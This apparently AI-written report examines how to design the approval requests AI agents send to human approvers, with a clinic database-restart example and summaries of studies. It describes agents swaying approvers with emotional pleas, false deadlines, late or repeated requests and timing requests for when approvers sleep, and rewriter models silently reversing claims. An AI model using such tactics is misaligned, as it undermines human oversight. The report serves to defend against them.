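| Deadline checks, holding actions and safe defaults | Automatic blocking when evidence is missing, without human approvers | None found |

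### Fixed fields

A form requires the same facts in every request. This is how it might look for the clinic, in the version where tomorrow's appointments open at 18:00:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restart the booking database without a backup | The command |
| Reason | Online booking is down, and a restart should fix it | The agent |
| People affected | If the restart waits, no patient sees a doctor later. If it loses records, staff must rebuild 300 patients' bookings | Telephone log and booking records |
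| Risk of acting | 5% chance of losing 400 staff hours (20 hours on average) | Record of past restarts |
| Reversibility | Staff can rebuild lost records only by hand | Recovery plan |
| Cost of waiting | 10 staff hours | Staffing records |
| Deadline | 18:00, when tomorrow's appointments open | Clinic schedule |

Mia's story does not fit into any of these fields, and the entry for people affected corrects what most readers would assume from it. If the telephones were down too, that entry might read "40 patients, some of them feverish children, wait another day". The field should allow a few words like these about the kind of harm, as well as a count.

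An agent can put false figures in a form as easily as in a letter, so as many entries as possible should come from a source other than the agent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this for the entry that describes the proposed action. They built a gateway, which is a program that runs on a separate machine and that the agent cannot alter. The gateway writes the approval card from the exact action the agent has proposed and carries out only that action if the approver agrees.

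The researchers then had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none without it. Most of those refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and only the card showed the placeholders. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a human approver would notice the same problems.

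The clinic's command would show that the agent plans to skip the backup, but not the 5% risk or the 10 hours. Those figures have to come from records or from someone's estimate, and the approver should be able to see which.

Agents can still put emotional wording in the "reason" field. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that treated whatever the agent wrote as true. Harmful actions succeeded 54% of the time whether this approver saw only the agent's description or the card with the agent's explanation attached, but only 5% of the time when it saw the card without the explanation. By contrast, removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the 15 language models. Human approvers could behave like the simulated approver or like the language models.

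Removing the agent's explanation would be risky, because the agent may know something that no field covers. A compromise is to show the explanation only after the approver has given a first answer based on the other fields. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose asking people to record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. They did not test this, but in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people who gave their own answer first followed less of the AI's faulty advice.

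### Structured handover in medicine

Hospital staff have used fixed formats for years to pass information to each other. In the SBAR format, the speaker describes the situation, the background and their assessment, then makes a recommendation. A nurse who phones a doctor at night to ask for a change of treatment is in a similar position to an agent asking for approval.

The evidence that SBAR helps patients is weak. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) found improvements in several hospitals but no benefit in a third of the studies, and most of the studies only compared results before and after hospitals adopted SBAR. *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas* cites a more favourable comparison of two hospitals, in which reported communication errors were 11% with SBAR and 31% without it. The hospital with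 SBAR had also trained its whole team, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025) reviewed newer evidence for *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a patient safety report from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The most rigorous SBAR study they describe is a randomised trial in seven German intensive care wards. Doctors used tablets that showed either an extended SBAR checklist or an unrelated one, so simply having a checklist could not explain any difference. Across 1,038 admissions, the SBAR checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmissions, though patients in the SBAR group had better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours.

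The review found stronger evidence for another format, I-PASS, which starts with how ill the patient is and ends with the listener repeating the main points. After nine training programmes for children's doctors introduced it, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. But the programmes also introduced workshops, supervision and a publicity campaign, and the two randomised trials of I-PASS found no significant effect on patients.

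A format also doesn't guarantee complete information. *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* reports that nurses' handovers became better organised but did not include significantly more of the required details. Software could solve this for agents by refusing to send a form with empty fields, but the entries could still be false.

None of these medical studies tested whether a format protects the listener from emotional language. A doctor can still hear alarm in a nurse's voice, and that alarm may be useful. A form can keep a warning and help the reader check it by including a measurement. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SBAR form that includes an early warning score, a number that hospitals calculate from signs such as a child's breathing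 and heart rate. An agent's form could similarly show the number of failed bookings in the past hour instead of the word "critical".

### Getting approvers to read the form

Plain text may go unread, especially by someone who sees the same form fifty times a day. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people responded less to a security warning the second time they saw it, and less still with further repetition. Their response recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

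Good design can make warnings effective. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, which protected people from malicious websites about 75–90% of the time. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) says that warnings work better when they interrupt people than when they appear as a small symbol, but that they should appear only when there is danger, because people get used to them.

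The right response to a browser warning is usually to leave the site. Some researchers therefore recommend "opinionated" design, which makes the safe choice easier or more prominent, as *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) notes. Approval requests often have no such default answer, and a form that always pushed people towards refusal would stop useful work. A sensible compromise would be to keep the fields in the same place and highlight only unusual entries, such as a missing backup. The agent should not control the rule for highlighting, because it could use it to emphasise the harm from waiting.

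### Showing the consequences of an action

The best human evidence on how to design agents' approval requests comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 study. It concerns actions that look harmless on their own but are harmful given the steps before them. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so a request that describes only the last step looks harmless.

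The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoices.

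| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Approvers were better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones with the consequence screen than with the short description. In the signal detection model, the distance between the two kinds of request grew from about 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. Approvers also raised their threshold for approval, from about −0.76 to −0.19, which alone would have reduced unsafe approvals by making them refuse more requests of both kinds.

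Whether organising the evidence helped is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

The better screens would also have larger drawbacks in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals, but people would refuse about 53 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. This would be worthwhile if the agent can delete a live database, but probably not if it only renames files.

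The study did not test whether the consequence screen protects people from a plea. At the clinic, such a screen might display "today's bookings exist only in this database, and the restart would run without a backup". An approver reading about Mia would then at least see these facts, which the plea leaves out.

### Neutral rewriting by another model

A neutral rewrite could keep the flexibility of ordinary prose while removing the emotional loading. For the original loaded clinic request, a separate model might work in four steps:

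1. **Extract the claims.** The request claims that booking is down, that a restart should fix it and that Mia's mother can't book her in. It also gives the risk of losing records and the cost of waiting.
2. **Check them against logs.** The fault is real, but the telephone log shows that staff are taking urgent bookings, so Mia's mother can book by telephone.
3. **Restate the relevant claims.** The result is close to the plain request, with a label on anything the model couldn't confirm.
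4. **Flag what it removed.** A note says: "Removed one patient's story. Telephone booking is available. Open the original."

The note lets the approver catch a bad deletion without reading every plea. But the rewrite achieves little if approvers always open the original, so developers should measure how often they do.

Research on automatic neutral writing predates today's large language models. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after editors removed bias. They trained two systems on pairs in which the editor had changed a single word. One system, which had separate parts for finding a biased word and rewriting the sentence, made exactly the same change as the human editor in 46% of test sentences, and people judged its versions less biased than the originals.

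The system tended to delete words instead of finding good replacements, and when the researchers directed it to change the word "massacre", it wrote "incident". A similar rewrite of an approval request could turn "the fire has reached the server room" into "there is an incident in the server room". Pryzant and colleagues recognised that such a system would need fact-checking to identify strong claims that are true.

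Newer models can follow detailed instructions to avoid emotional language. *MANTIS* (2026), a project on testing fake-news detectors, instructs a model to remove alarmist and other emotional wording without changing how certain the facts sound. Without such an instruction, a model may add emotional language. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models increased both positive and negative emotional language when they revised people's essays.

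In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rewrite 800 news texts in calmer language. A classifier's combined score for anger, fear and surprise fell by 13% on average, but hardly changed for world news, where words such as "explosion" described what had happened. Inoshita treats this as a limitation, but it is reassuring for approval requests because it suggests that a careful rewrite can preserve a true warning. However, the rewritten texts were harder to read, which is a problem if approvers are already skimming.

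An automatic check found that 1.9% of the rewrites contradicted the original. The harm from emotional wording may also be small. If 100 of 1,000 requests should be refused, the earlier estimates imply that naming a victim in all of them would cause about three extra mistaken approvals, and alarming language about nine. Rewriting all 1,000 requests would produce about 19 contradictions at the same error rate. Many of those would not change the approver's answer, and the rate for requests may differ from the rate for news, but an error-prone rewriter could plausibly do more harm than the emotional wording it removes. Rewriting only the roughly 3% of requests that an LLM judge flags as loaded would produce less than one contradiction on average.

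Some errors are more likely when a request contains a claim that the rewriter rejects. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. One document in each pair made a claim that models accept, and the other made one that they reject, such as medical misinformation. The researchers then had 22 versions of language models summarize the documents. Safety-trained models were 4 to 32 percentage points less faithful to the claims they rejected. Some openly refused or added a disclaimer, but others reported the opposite of the document's claim without indicating that they had changed it. One version of the open model Tulu 3 did this for 47% of the rejected claims on safety-related topics.

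The models were mostly faithful on matters where they had no firm belief, which would include whether a particular clinic's telephones work. The danger is that a rewriter will distort a claim that is unusual but true. For example, an agent might correctly warn that running the backup now would overwrite the last good copy of the records. A rewriter that has learned that backups are always safe could soften or reverse the warning. Asking the model to reason first may not help, since Zahraei and colleagues found that this made the problem worse in larger models.

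Checking against records should catch some of these errors, but it isn't guaranteed to. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) connected three models to a medical database while they summarised clinical trials, and an automatic faithfulness score rose by only 0.013. For approval requests, ordinary software should also compare the numbers, names and times in the original with those in the rewrite, which it can do without interpreting the text.

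The rewriter may also misread a schedule in the same way as the agent if both use the same underlying model, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's generosity. Using a model from another developer reduces that risk. But if that model reads only the agent's request, it will repeat a false deadline in calmer language, and the approver may trust the deadline more because a second system appears to have reviewed it.

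### Checking the deadline

A deadline check has to use a source that the agent cannot alter. Kodathala and colleagues describe two agents that correctly distrusted an email purportedly from their owner. The agents then tried to verify it by asking the owner's chat account, which an attacker might also have controlled. Asking an agent whether its own request is really urgent has the same weakness.

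If the agent must name the source of every deadline, software outside the agent can check the clinic's schedule and label the deadline "confirmed", "contradicted" or "could not check". Without the third label, an approver could mistake missing evidence for evidence that the deadline is false. The software can also show when the fault began, which would reveal that an agent had known about it since noon and waited until 17:58 to ask.

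Even an imperfect check could help a great deal. Agent A, in the earlier example, claimed urgency in 620 of 1,000 requests, and only 80 of those claims were true. If the software correctly settles 90% of both the true and the false claims and cannot check the rest, it will confirm 72 and reject 486. The approver will then see 134 requests marked urgent, 72 confirmed and 62 unchecked. About 60% of them will be truly urgent, compared with 13% without the check. The check would help less with deadlines that were given only by telephone or that exist only in someone's memory.

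### Holding actions

When nobody can check a deadline in time, the agent may be able to do something reversible that reduces the cost of delay. Suppose the clinic can copy its most important records in a few minutes, using one staff hour, and that the copy would reduce the work of rebuilding lost records from 400 hours to 100:

| Option | Expected cost in staff hours |
|---|---|
| Restart now without a backup | 0.05 × 400 = 20 |
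| Wait for the full backup | 10 |
| Make the quick copy, then restart | 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 |

The copy is useful whatever the approver decides next, and it makes approving the restart the right answer. An approver given only a yes-or-no request would never see this option. Wang and colleagues describe systems that also let people edit an action before approving it, so an approver could add the copy.

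An agent should not decide for itself which actions count as harmless, because it could call a risky one "temporary". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then allowing each one, blocking it or referring it to a person. The paper does not test this design, which depends on sorting the actions correctly. For example, copying patient records is easy to undo if the copy stays on the clinic's own server, but not if it goes to an outside company.

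### What happens when nobody answers

If silence past a deadline counts as approval, an agent can get any request through without persuading anyone by sending it while the approver is asleep. For most actions, it is safer to treat silence as a refusal.

That rule is wrong when waiting does more harm than acting. If a pipe bursts in the server room and nobody replies to the agent's request, an agent that can shut off the water should do so. The clinic should choose these exceptions in advance, when no one is under pressure, and limit them to specific actions. For everything else, the agent could take an approved holding action and contact a second person.

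No study covered here tested what agents should do when an approver fails to answer. The nearest evidence is in another part of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where software blocked an action if it broke the user's rules or if there was too little evidence to tell. Two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the block, and in 6 and 7 with it. They completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with the block, down from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120.

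The software disrupted more harmless work when it had only part of the agent's history. One of the models then completed 77% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83% when the software had the full record. A strict default would therefore disrupt more harmless work at a clinic with incomplete logs, and staff might be tempted to turn it off.

Refusing by default also gives an agent a reason to keep asking. Kodathala and colleagues limited how many requests an agent could send and locked it out after three refusals. Against a simulated human approver, repeated requests succeeded every time without these limits and about half the time with them. An agent that gets no answer about the restart should therefore update its original request instead of sending a new one. The approver then wakes to one up-to-date form instead of sixty messages.
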